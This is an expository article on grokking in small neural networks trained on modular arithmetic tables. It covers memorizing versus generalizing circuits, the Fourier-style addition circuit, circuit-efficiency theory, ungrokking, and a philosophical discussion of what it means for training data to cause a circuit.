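# What training-data experiments on grokking networks show about how data causes circuits

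## Grokking, circuits and what counts as a cause

Grokking is an often abrupt improvement in a neural network's performance on new examples, long after it has fitted its training examples. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. The weights can produce these matches by storing each example, which doesn't help with new cases, or by carrying out the rule behind the examples, which also works on new cases. A network that groks stores the examples first and learns the rule much later.

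Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny and their tasks have exact answers, so researchers can often work out which procedure a trained network runs. They also have complete control of the training set, so they can add examples, change the mix or corrupt the labels, then train again and compare. This makes grokking convenient for studying how data causes circuits, which are parts of a network's internal computation that carry out an identifiable procedure from input to output. Causation is still difficult to establish, because it is hard to change one property of a training set without changing others.

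### Filling in a table

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), after training small networks on tables of arithmetic. One table covered addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The table has 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 cells. They trained the network on a random share of the cells and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so nothing in the input showed that 51 is next to 50. The network could learn only from how the symbols combined with one another, a task Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku.

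Their network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. Its accuracy is the share of questions for which it ranks the right answer highest. Loss, a finer measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. It is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the right answers, and it grows steeply as the network puts more of its probability elsewhere. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training set, so they can keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%.

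Power and colleagues' best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 weight updates. Test accuracy hardly moved until about 100,000 updates and approached 100% only near the millionth. Test loss rose for much of this delay, which means the network was giving less and less probability to the right answers on unseen cells. At 50,000 updates, the run would have looked like a plain case of memorization.

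Power and colleagues chose the settings of that extreme run to show how late the improvement can come. In particular, they left out weight decay, a training penalty that pushes a network's weights toward zero. At the strength they used in most of their other runs, weight decay shrinks every weight by a tenth of a percent at each update, on top of whatever change lowers the loss. A weight that contributes nothing to the loss therefore halves in about 700 updates. On one of their tables, weight decay more than halved the number of training examples the network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried.

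Power and colleagues' most useful result about the effect of data is how training time depends on the size of the training set. They used a different table, which lists the result of performing one rearrangement of five objects after another. There are 120 such rearrangements, so the table has 14,400 cells. They trained networks on various shares of this table with seven seeds (a seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and other random choices) and recorded the median number of updates before test accuracy reached 99%. When the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the number of updates by 40 to 50%. If the 1% means one hundredth of the table, training on 25% of the table takes between five and eight times as many updates as training on 30%.

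As the training set shrank, the time to fit it stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates and tended to fall. Test accuracy still reached 100% across a range of set sizes, but it took more updates to get there with less data. In most of machine learning, less data gives a worse network.

When trained on less than some share of the table, no network generalized within the allotted updates. Such a network might never have generalized, or the researchers might have stopped it too soon. These possibilities are very hard to tell apart from an accuracy curve when each percent of data removed multiplies the time needed to generalize.

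### Two kinds of circuit

A toy example shows what changes inside a network that groks. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to report whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are noise, but with only 1,200 training strings, the network can use them to tell one string from another. Early in training, the network had large weights on all thirty digits and was right only about the training strings. By the end, the weights on the 27 noise digits had shrunk to almost nothing, and the network was right about new strings too.

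Early in training, the weights form a memorizing circuit, which gives the right answers only on the training examples. Later they form a generalizing circuit, which computes the underlying rule and so is also right on unseen examples. Pearce and colleagues found that most of the weights moved smoothly from one arrangement to the other. Test performance jumped when weight decay removed the last of the weights attached to the noise.

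Speaking of just two circuits is a simplification. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesizes that only two families of circuits, memorizing and generalizing, matter for the loss in modular addition. It builds on this hypothesis to propose a critical dataset size, the number of training examples at which both families are equally efficient. The hypothesis is reasonable for a task with one simple rule, but it would need an argument for tasks with several workable rules.

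### How a network adds on a circle

In the thirty-digit task, the researchers knew the rule in advance and could guess what the generalizing circuit would look like. Modular addition is more interesting because most people would not have come up with the circuit that forms. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and trained on the whole set at every update, with weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after roughly 10,000 updates. Nanda, Chan and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the trained network computes.

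The method works like a clock face. The numbers 0 to 112 sit at equal distances around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πa/113. Turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b ends at the angle for a + b, and sums wrap around at 113 because a full turn returns to the same point. Consecutive numbers can also sit k places apart, which puts a at the angle 2πka/113, and k is then called the frequency. If w stands for 2πk/113, the network works as follows.

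1. Its input layer turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b into the pair cos(wb), sin(wb).
2. Its middle layers multiply these values and combine the products by the school formulas for adding angles: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, its output layer turns back through the angle for c, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
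4. The output layer adds up these cosines over a few key frequencies k. The total is the score of c, and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens exactly when c equals a + b modulo 113, so every frequency contributes 1 to the right answer.

The network uses several frequencies because a single one gives the right answer the highest score by only a small margin. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. With k = 17, that wrong answer scores only about 0.59, but an answer wrong by 20 scores about 0.998, because 17 × 20 is 340, which is one more than 3 × 113. Every frequency has a near-tie like this, because 113 is prime and multiplying by k therefore only reorders the possible errors. Adding frequencies widens the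 margin because their near-ties occur at different wrong answers.

| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 17 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.998 | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| Wrong by 7 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Wrong by 20 | 0.44 | 0.998 | 1.44 |

With these two frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 7 and scores 0.13 below the right answer. With a single frequency, the gap is about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

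A tiny gap between the correct answer's score and the others would be enough for perfect accuracy but not for a low loss, since nearly equal scores turn into nearly equal probabilities. The network could widen the gap by multiplying all its scores by a huge factor, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Pearce and colleagues, who found the same kind of solution for addition modulo 67, give this as the reason the network uses several frequencies.

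The pattern of cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, which suggests that the network really runs this procedure. Better evidence comes from ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation to see how its answers change. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five key frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been doing slight harm. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies between the middle layer and the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from blind guessing among 113 answers.

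The procedure appears in more than one network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does modular addition on pictures. The details vary, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing only the training settings led to a different circuit for the same task.

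### Three stages

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies of the finished network, they could look for the circuit earlier in training, before it had any visible effect. They used two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the generalizing circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the network's error on its training examples, so it rises as the answers come to depend more on the generalizing circuit and less on memorized pairs.

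Training went through three stages. During memorization, which lasted for the first 1,400 updates, the network fitted the training set without using the key frequencies. Circuit formation followed, until about update 9,400. Training loss and test loss both stayed flat during this stage, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the total size of the weights decreased. Cleanup lasted until about update 14,000. Weight decay removed what remained of the memorizing circuit, and the test loss dropped only then.

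So the jump in test accuracy marks the end of a gradual process. The generalizing circuit is present well before the jump, but the memorizing circuit still outweighs it on unseen pairs. If changing the data makes accuracy rise earlier or later, the change may have affected how fast the circuit formed or how long the cleanup took, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. In five runs that differed only in their seeds, memorization was always over by about update 1,400, but the later stages came at different times. Comparing one run on each of two training sets therefore proves little about timing.

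### What it takes to be a cause

Suppose a researcher trains one network on 30% of a table and another on 40%, and the second generalizes sooner. Did the extra data cause that? The philosopher James Woodward gives the most useful account of what this question means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* places his account in a family of theories that regard causes as handles for manipulating their effects. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X, in some background conditions, would change Y, so the answer depends largely on which interventions count as suitable.

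Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses a drug trial to explain what counts as an intervention. Researchers want to know whether taking a drug (X) makes patients recover (Y), so they give it to some patients and withhold it from others. For this to be an intervention, the researchers' assignment must determine who takes the drug. If patients in the untreated group buy it at a pharmacy, the comparison is spoiled. The assignment must also affect recovery only through the drug. This fails if patients learn which group they are in and hope helps some of them recover. The assignment must not be caused by something that affects recovery by another route, as it would be if doctors gave the drug to whoever looked strongest. And it must leave the other causes of recovery unchanged, so the clinic cannot improve the treated patients' diet at the same time.

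A change that breaks one of the last three conditions is a confounded intervention, meaning that someone tried to change one variable and also changed another possible cause of the outcome. Patients in a drug trial with this flaw may well recover, and the trial may well be the reason, but nobody can attribute the recovery to the drug. Not everything that changes along with X is a confounder, however. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, treated patients will have fewer bacteria, which affects their recovery. Woodward points out that this is harmless because the bacterium lies on the causal path from the drug to recovery. The trial is confounded only if the intervention is also connected to recovery by a path that bypasses the drug.

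Training sets fit this scheme quite well. The researcher writes the training file, so it is easy to ensure that the researcher alone sets the value of X. A researcher can also start two networks from identical weights and train them on different data, whereas no medical trial can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. Paths around X are harder to rule out. Adding examples from a fixed table raises both the number of examples and coverage, the share of all possible inputs that appears in the training set. In the 113-by-113 table, nobody can change one without the other. A bigger table would separate them, but it would also change the task.

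Cutting the training set can also affect learning indirectly, through the training procedure. Power and colleagues used batches of 512 examples per update, or half the training set if that was smaller, so cutting a training set of fewer than 1,024 examples also cut the batch size. This does not affect their measurement on the table of rearrangements, where 25% of the cells is 3,600 examples. But with a fixed batch size, the network sees each example more often when the training set is smaller, about every seven updates at 25% compared with more than eight at 30%. It seems unlikely that this extra repetition explains the slowdown, because it would have to delay learning the rule, but the experiment does not rule this out.

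Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorizing more examples takes a more complex solution, while the complexity of the rule doesn't depend on the size of the training set. If so, adding data changes the size of the memorizing circuit, which in turn favors the generalizing one. This would explain how the data has its effect, so it is consistent with calling the data a cause.

### Causes have a range

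The phrase "in some background conditions" matters as much to the definition as "suitable" does. The *Encyclopedia* entry defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x as a difference, Y(x, B) − Y(x′, B), where each Y is the value that results when an intervention sets X, and B stands for the circumstances, including the other causes of Y. The difference may grow, shrink or vanish under a different B. A drug that kills one bacterium still causes recovery in the patients it helps, even though it does nothing for patients with another. Woodward accordingly allows that a causal generalization can hold within some domain and have exceptions outside it. Causal claims also vary in how much they depend on the circumstances. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, argues that people treat a causal claim as defective, or at least odd, when small changes in the circumstances would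 overturn it.

Grokking is sensitive in this sense. Pearce and colleagues, who call it "a contingent phenomenon", trained more than a thousand networks on the thirty-digit task under different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks never got past memorizing. With somewhat more, they grokked. With more still, training and test loss fell together, with almost no delay, and under the strongest weight decay the networks learned nothing. A claim such as "more data brings generalization forward" might therefore be true in the middle of this range but meaningless at either end, where the networks either don't generalize or do so with almost no delay to shorten.

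The claim that grokking needs weight decay is a good example of one whose range of conditions has not been established. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some substitute for it, and in a typical run without it the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the generalizing circuit was not forming. Yet Power and colleagues' million-update division run had no weight decay and eventually generalized. The experiments differ in the operation, the number of layers, the share of the table used for training and the batch size. They also differ in length. Nanda and colleagues' standard run stopped at 40,000 updates, when the division network had not yet begun to improve. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, report that researchers still disagree on whether weight decay is necessary or only helpful. They list the strength of weight decay,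 the scale of the initial weights and the share of data used for training as the main influences on the delay, and review eleven proposed mechanisms without settling on one. An experiment on data has to fix the strength of weight decay and the scale of the initial weights, and its result strictly holds only for the values chosen.

### Whether, when, which

The effect, Y, also needs to be specified. Woodward, following the philosopher David Lewis, notes that a cause can affect whether, when and how something happens. For circuits, this gives three outcomes to distinguish: whether a generalizing circuit wins out over memorization, when it does so, and which generalizing circuit it is. In modular addition, the circuits might differ in their key frequencies or use different procedures altogether.

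Biologists make a related distinction between permissive and instructive causes. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses how the presence of a single protein can set off the formation of an entire body part in an embryo. The protein is usually described as merely permitting the process, whereas an instructive cause affects what gets built. Data could be either kind of cause. If any large enough sample of the table leads to the same spread of circuits, the number of examples is permissive, because it lets generalization happen without affecting the form it takes. To show that data is an instructive cause, an experiment has to produce different circuits by changing the data while keeping the seeds and training settings fixed.

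To interpret any experiment of this kind, we need to know which of the three outcomes changed, what else changed along with the data, whether the researchers examined the circuit or inferred it from accuracy, and over what range of settings the result holds.

In Power and colleagues' experiment on the table of rearrangements, networks trained on fewer examples generalized later but reached the same final accuracy. The smallest training sets may also have affected whether networks generalized at all, but the experiment limited the number of updates, so we can't tell. Changing the number of examples also changed coverage and the number of repetitions per example. The result therefore supports a claim about the size of the training set in this setup, but doesn't show which of the three factors was responsible.

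The measurement does not show which circuits the networks learned. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of some trained networks and found recognizable structure, such as a circular arrangement of the numbers for modular addition, but they did not trace a procedure from input to output. Such structure is weak evidence anyway, because Pearce and colleagues found a small network that memorized its training data even though it arranged its numbers in a periodic pattern.

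The waiting time grew in a similar way on every table for which Power and colleagues could get a network to generalize. They could not get one to generalize on some tables. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its training set but did not generalize, even when trained on 95% of the cells.

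## Changing the number of examples in modular addition

Power and colleagues found that networks take far longer to generalize when they have fewer training examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer an explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They also argue that below a certain number of examples, a network trained with weight decay ends up memorizing even if it has already learned the rule. To test this, they trained networks until they could add modulo 113, then removed most of the examples.

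### Large scores from small weights

A network turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training then lowers the sum of two terms:

loss = average of −log(e^(score of the right answer) / sum of e^(score) over all answers) + (α/2) × P²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the training examples. The second is weight decay, where α is its strength and P is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

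Even when a network gets every training answer right, it can lower the first term by scaling up its scores. Suppose the right answer scores 5 more than each of the other 112. Its probability is 0.57 and the loss is 0.56. If the network doubles its scores, the gap becomes 10, the probability 0.995 and the loss 0.005. Larger scores require larger weights, which raise the second term, so training settles where scaling up further would raise the second term as much as it lowers the first.

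A circuit's *efficiency* is how large its output scores are for a given weight norm, the total size of its weights. Varma and colleagues scale circuits to the same average score and compare their norms; the circuit with the smaller norm is more efficient. If two circuits both get the training answers right, a network can strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other, which reduces its penalty on weight size while keeping its scores the same.

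*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model with two weights that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The model starts with weights of −1 and 1 and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that sum to 2 will fit. Training first raises both weights equally, to about 0 and 2. With these weights, the model would answer 2 instead of 4 when given 3 and 1. The squares of these weights sum to 4, while the squares of 1 and 1 sum to 2, so weight decay slowly moves the weights toward 1 and 1, where the model can add any two numbers.

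Varma and colleagues argue that grokking needs three conditions. The network must be able to learn both a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit that do well on the training set. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient than the memorizing one. It must also be slower to learn, or the network would generalize straight away.

Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough to produce grokking with a simulation in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables and training can only scale each table up or down. The memorizing table needed twice the norm of the generalizing one, but training could scale it up faster. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably around update 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one, so test loss fell late. Test loss never fell when they made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, and it fell along with training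 loss when they made both tables equally quick to scale up. They put the conditions in by hand, so the simulation doesn't show whether a real network meets them.

Varma and colleagues also proved how strength is divided at the lowest loss among circuits that give identical scores on the training set. The division depends on κ, defined so that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the strength. If κ is below 2, every circuit gets some, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the norm it needs. The simulation used a κ of 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a circuit that needs twice the norm gets one eighth of the strength. The weight decay coefficient, α, affects how large the scores become but not how strength is divided.

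### Where the costs cross

The number of examples matters because it affects how much weight the memorizing circuit needs. If a network is trained on some examples and then trained again with one more, the second solution also fits the smaller set. If it needed less weight than the first, training on the smaller set should have found it already. An extra example therefore can't reduce the weight needed. The weight stays the same if the first solution already gives the right answer to the new example, and increases if it doesn't.

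As training examples are added, the parameter norm a generalizing circuit needs should stay flat because the circuit already gets every new example right, while a memorizing circuit gets nearly all of them wrong and should need a larger and larger norm. With a handful of examples, memorizing surely needs the smaller norm. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two norms may cross the *critical dataset size*. They note that an addition table might be too small to reach this size even if the network trains on every cell.

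This example uses invented numbers to show how the crossing works. Suppose memorizing takes 2 units of squared weight per example and the general rule takes 3,000 units in total. The last column applies the formula above with κ = 1.2.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Strength of the generalizing circuit relative to the memorizing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 750 | 3,000 | 1/8 |
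| 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 8 |

In this made-up case, the critical size is 1,500. With four times as many examples, memorizing them requires four times the squared weight norm, or twice the norm, and the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong.

The argument assumes that training finds the cheapest solution available. Real training often doesn't, and this turns out to matter a good deal.

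### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from this theory and tested them on one-layer transformers, with the same 12,769-cell table as Nanda and colleagues. Each update used the whole training set.

The researchers first measured how large a weight norm each kind of circuit needs to produce a score of a given size, which required networks containing only one kind. To get memorizing networks, they gave the training examples random labels, so that there was no rule to learn. To get generalizing networks, they trained on large sets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the cosine pattern that Nanda and colleagues had identified. They varied the seed, the number of examples and the strength of weight decay. As the training set grew, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score, while the norm that generalizing networks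 needed stayed the same.

That is good evidence that memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The evidence that the rule's efficiency stays constant is weaker for small training sets, where the two efficiencies cross, because the generalizing networks were trained on large ones. Efficiency also varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because some choices of key frequencies are more efficient than others. If so, each run has its own critical training-set size.

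The next two predictions concern what Varma and colleagues named *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the full table, then continued training on only part of it. If that part is smaller than the critical size, memorizing is more efficient, so the network should drift back to it. As predicted, accuracy on the removed cells fell, in the worst cases to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. One set of runs used seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten seeds each. The smallest sizes led to poor accuracy, and some intermediate sizes led to partial accuracy.

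The theory also predicts that final accuracy will drop sharply when the remaining set is reduced to around the critical size, and that the drop will occur at the same size for every strength of weight decay. Both predictions held, and the accuracy curves for different strengths were nearly identical. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks and again found ungrokking, in most cases with a threshold that did not depend on weight decay.

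Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they train on something new. In these experiments, however, the researchers only removed examples, and the remaining ones were all consistent with the rule. A general account of forgetting would not have predicted the sharp threshold, or that the threshold does not depend on weight decay.

The fourth prediction was looser, allowing two outcomes near the critical size. Depending on κ, either one circuit takes over completely or both contribute to the output. The second outcome would produce *semi-grokking*, a late rise to middling test accuracy. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, and one that they show in detail reached 83% test accuracy.

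Six in 200 is not many, and several of these runs might not have finished. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of updates before generalizing fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million updates, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as the norm of its weights suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a second, more efficient generalizing circuit, and they guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more training. So semi-grokking shows that intermediate states exist and can last a long time, but it is weak evidence that training ends there.

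### Failure or delay

A network that starts from random weights and doesn't generalize may only need more training, so researchers often overestimate the minimum share of examples needed. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found no grokking from scratch in 30,000 iterations with 20% of a modular addition table, and describe generalization as impossible below about 25%. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also put the minimum near 25%, for addition modulo 113. But *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 as its standard setting for producing grokking, and the run with 1,532 examples had only 12% of its table.

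*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that networks could not reach 50% accuracy on modular addition with 1,000 or 1,500 examples. But the delays it measures are in the hundreds and thousands of steps, while Varma and colleagues' networks sometimes took tens of millions of steps with 1,500 examples or more. Gromov (2023) is more careful in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, writing that the critical share of the data is hard to determine because the waits near it are so long, and that a network that seems to fail at around 20% might just need an extremely long time.

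These figures depend mostly on how long the networks were trained. The smallest training set on which a network generalizes within some number of updates differs from the size at which two circuits are equally efficient, although the literature uses the same name for both.

Ungrokking avoids much of this problem. The network starts with a working generalizing circuit, so if it later loses the circuit, slow formation can't be the reason. Varma and colleagues also found that networks that started with a generalizing circuit always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights on the same small training set. Many of the randomly initialized networks had therefore reached a worse solution than was available.

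Losing a circuit takes time too, so a network that still gets most answers right just above the apparent threshold might have lost more accuracy with further training. On the nine other tasks, the researchers stopped training after 100,000 steps. Ungrokking experiments also test whether a network keeps a generalizing circuit, and their results may not apply to whether it forms one.

### What else changes with the number of examples

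Changing the number of training examples also changes the test set, because the test set is the rest of a fixed table. In the ungrokking runs, the test set had 12,379 cells when the network trained on 390 examples and 11,275 when it trained on 1,494. This difference of about 9% could hardly turn near-zero accuracy into near-perfect accuracy, since both test sets are random samples of the same table.

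A subtler problem is that addition gives the same answer in either order. A network that stores 20 + 50 and treats 50 + 20 as the same question will get the second one right without learning to add. Varma and colleagues mention that networks can memorize in this way. As the training set grows, it contains the reversed form of more test questions, so a network that only memorizes in this way would score higher, with about 3% accuracy at 390 examples and about 12% at 1,494. The effect is too small to explain the threshold here, but it would be serious in an experiment that trains on half the addition table.

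The number of examples probably doesn't affect the network through the averaging in the loss. Each example counts for less in a larger training set, while the penalty on the weights stays the same, so adding examples is a bit like strengthening weight decay. If this explained the effect, the threshold would have moved with weight decay, but it hardly did.

Coverage, the share of the table used for training, is harder to separate from the number of examples, because the two always rise together on a fixed table. The theory is about the number, because each stored answer takes up weight. Gromov found that the critical share falls as the modulus grows, which is evidence against a fixed share being the deciding factor. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rule for a larger modulus could take a different amount of weight.

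Varma and colleagues have no description of the memorizing circuit, so they measure memorization indirectly. In networks that contain a mixture, they count the part of the output that fits the cosine pattern as generalizing and everything else as memorizing. A third kind of circuit would therefore count as memorization. The two parts are also hard to tell apart on the training examples, where both raise the output for the right answer, and Varma and colleagues say that their method probably overstates the generalizing part. These problems weaken their detailed comparisons of circuit strength, but they don't affect the main ungrokking result, which is based only on accuracy. The method has only a minor role in the efficiency measurements.

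### The same data from a different start

Varma and colleagues found that the result of training on a given number of examples depends on the network's starting point. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started from a generalizing solution ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. The critical size therefore doesn't depend only on the relative efficiency of the memorizing and generalizing circuits.

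Training on 1,500 examples can preserve an existing generalizing circuit, yet a new network trained on the same examples can remain stuck at memorizing for millions of updates. Training on the full table probably produces an efficient generalizing circuit that a randomly initialized network seldom finds from few examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

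That seems right, so the experiments show that the number of examples affects whether the network ends up using a generalizing circuit, but that the effect depends on where the network started. A claim such as "this network needs 1,500 examples" is incomplete without that starting point.

In another example, Singh and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 107 to match the probabilities produced by a teacher, a second network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The network generalized quickly from 20% of its addition table. The same network had failed to generalize within 30,000 iterations when trained on the answers alone. A teacher's probabilities contain more information than the answers do, so the experiment changes the information in the training data as well as the route to the solution. Still, it shows that a network can fit that few examples with a solution that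 generalizes.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends Varma and colleagues' experiments to networks of different widths and finds that wider networks generalize from fewer examples.

### Other explanations of the size effect

Several other theories also predict that networks generalize sooner with more data and fail to generalize with too little, so Power and colleagues' original result can't distinguish between the theories.

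*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains the threshold by how much the data reveals about the structure of the task. The paper studies ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with a network that gives each number a position, adds two positions together and computes an answer from the result. If the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which equal 14, the simplest solution places the numbers so that the positions of 6 and 8 have the same sum as those of 5 and 9. Each pair of examples with the same answer gives an equation for the positions. With enough equations, the only possible arrangement is an evenly spaced line, and the network then correctly answers sums it was not trained on.

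There are 55 possible sums if order doesn't count. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues calculated that a training set becomes likely to determine how the network arranges the numbers once it contains around 40% of these sums, and their trained networks began to generalize at about the same share. Their theory also predicts that networks generalize sooner with more training examples, because the numbers move into that arrangement faster.

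Varma and colleagues object that this theory doesn't explain semi-grokking. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an arrangement that is only partly fixed could get some answers right. The run with 1,532 examples is harder to explain with this theory, because the network trained on the same equations throughout, yet stayed at 55% test accuracy for 10 million updates before reaching 100%.

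Ungrokking is the better test. An evenly spaced line satisfies every equation in the full table, so it still satisfies those that remain after the researchers remove some examples. Removing examples therefore would not by itself push a network out of the right arrangement. Some other pressure has to do that, and the penalty on the weights can supply it.

The theory in *Omnigrok* is closer to Varma and colleagues'. Training loss can be low at any weight norm above a certain level, but test loss is low only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts with large weights soon fits its training set, while its norm is still above that range. Weight decay then slowly lowers the norm. More data widens the range, so the norm has less far to fall, and with too little data the range disappears. The theory predicts that the delay before the network generalizes should be inversely proportional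 to the strength of weight decay, and for addition modulo 113 this held as the strength varied roughly a hundredfold. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark started a network at a slightly reduced norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose together and grokking almost vanished.

Varma and colleagues regard this work as consistent with theirs, and most of its results fit both theories. The theories differ over whether the norm has to fall. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) reproduced two earlier experiments, one in which a network grokked as its norm shrank and one in which the norm was growing. Singh and colleagues also saw rising norms in networks that generalized. Rising norms are a problem for any theory in which shrinking weights are the cause. Efficiency is a ratio, so it can improve while the norm grows if the scores grow faster.

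In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) describe grokking in terms of two regions of weight settings, those that give a low loss on the training set and those that give a low loss on the test set. If the two regions overlap only partly, a network can enter the first region and take a long time to reach the overlap. Each additional example rules out some settings, so with more data the regions shrink and come to coincide.

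The most interesting experiment kept the number of examples fixed and changed which ones were used for training. It split the table for addition modulo 97 into training and test halves, but always put a + b and b + a in the same half. With 4,705 training examples, about as many as in the usual random split, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, whereas the random split produced grokking. Grokking came back when more of the mirrored pairs were divided between the two halves.

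The reason seems to be that the special split contains less information. Tian and colleagues treated a + b and b + a as the same sum, then measured the share of sums that had at least one version in the training set. A random half of the table covers 75% of them, and the special split only 50%. In random splits, grokking appeared as this share rose from 64% to 70%. In splits that kept some mirrored pairs together, it appeared between 65% and 68%. The two transitions are much closer by this measure than by the number of examples.

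So the raw number of examples can't be the whole cause, because some of them are near-duplicates. This is compatible with the efficiency theory, since a network should need less weight to memorize a + b and b + a as one fact than as two. The overlap also makes it hard to tell whether mirrored pairs matter because they take less weight to memorize or because they add little information about the rule.

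The special split failed to produce grokking, but it may well do so with weight decay or longer training. Tian and colleagues trained for 150,000 passes through the data without weight decay. By their measure, the special split covers about as many distinct sums as a random 30% of the table, and Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113.

The geometric account explains the size effect less specifically than the other theories do. It describes where a network could go but not why it would leave the overlap. Removing examples enlarges the training region, so a network that has already generalized is still inside it. Explaining ungrokking again requires something that makes the memorizing solution preferable.

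In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long networks of various sizes take to fit random labels and how long they take to generalize on modular division when trained on half the table. Small networks generalized before they could have memorized, so they showed no delay. Networks began to grok consistently at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Larger tables contain more to memorize, and at moduli of 197 and 199 no size of network grokked in all ten runs. These results complement the efficiency theory, which is about which solution lasts. Speed determines whether a network memorizes before it generalizes, and so whether there is any delay.

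### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues' theory depends on weight decay, because without it large weights carry no penalty. The model that learned from 1 + 1 = 2 would stay at weights of 0 and 2 forever. Yet some networks grok without weight decay, including the one in Power and colleagues' long run on division and those that Tian and colleagues trained on ordinary random splits.

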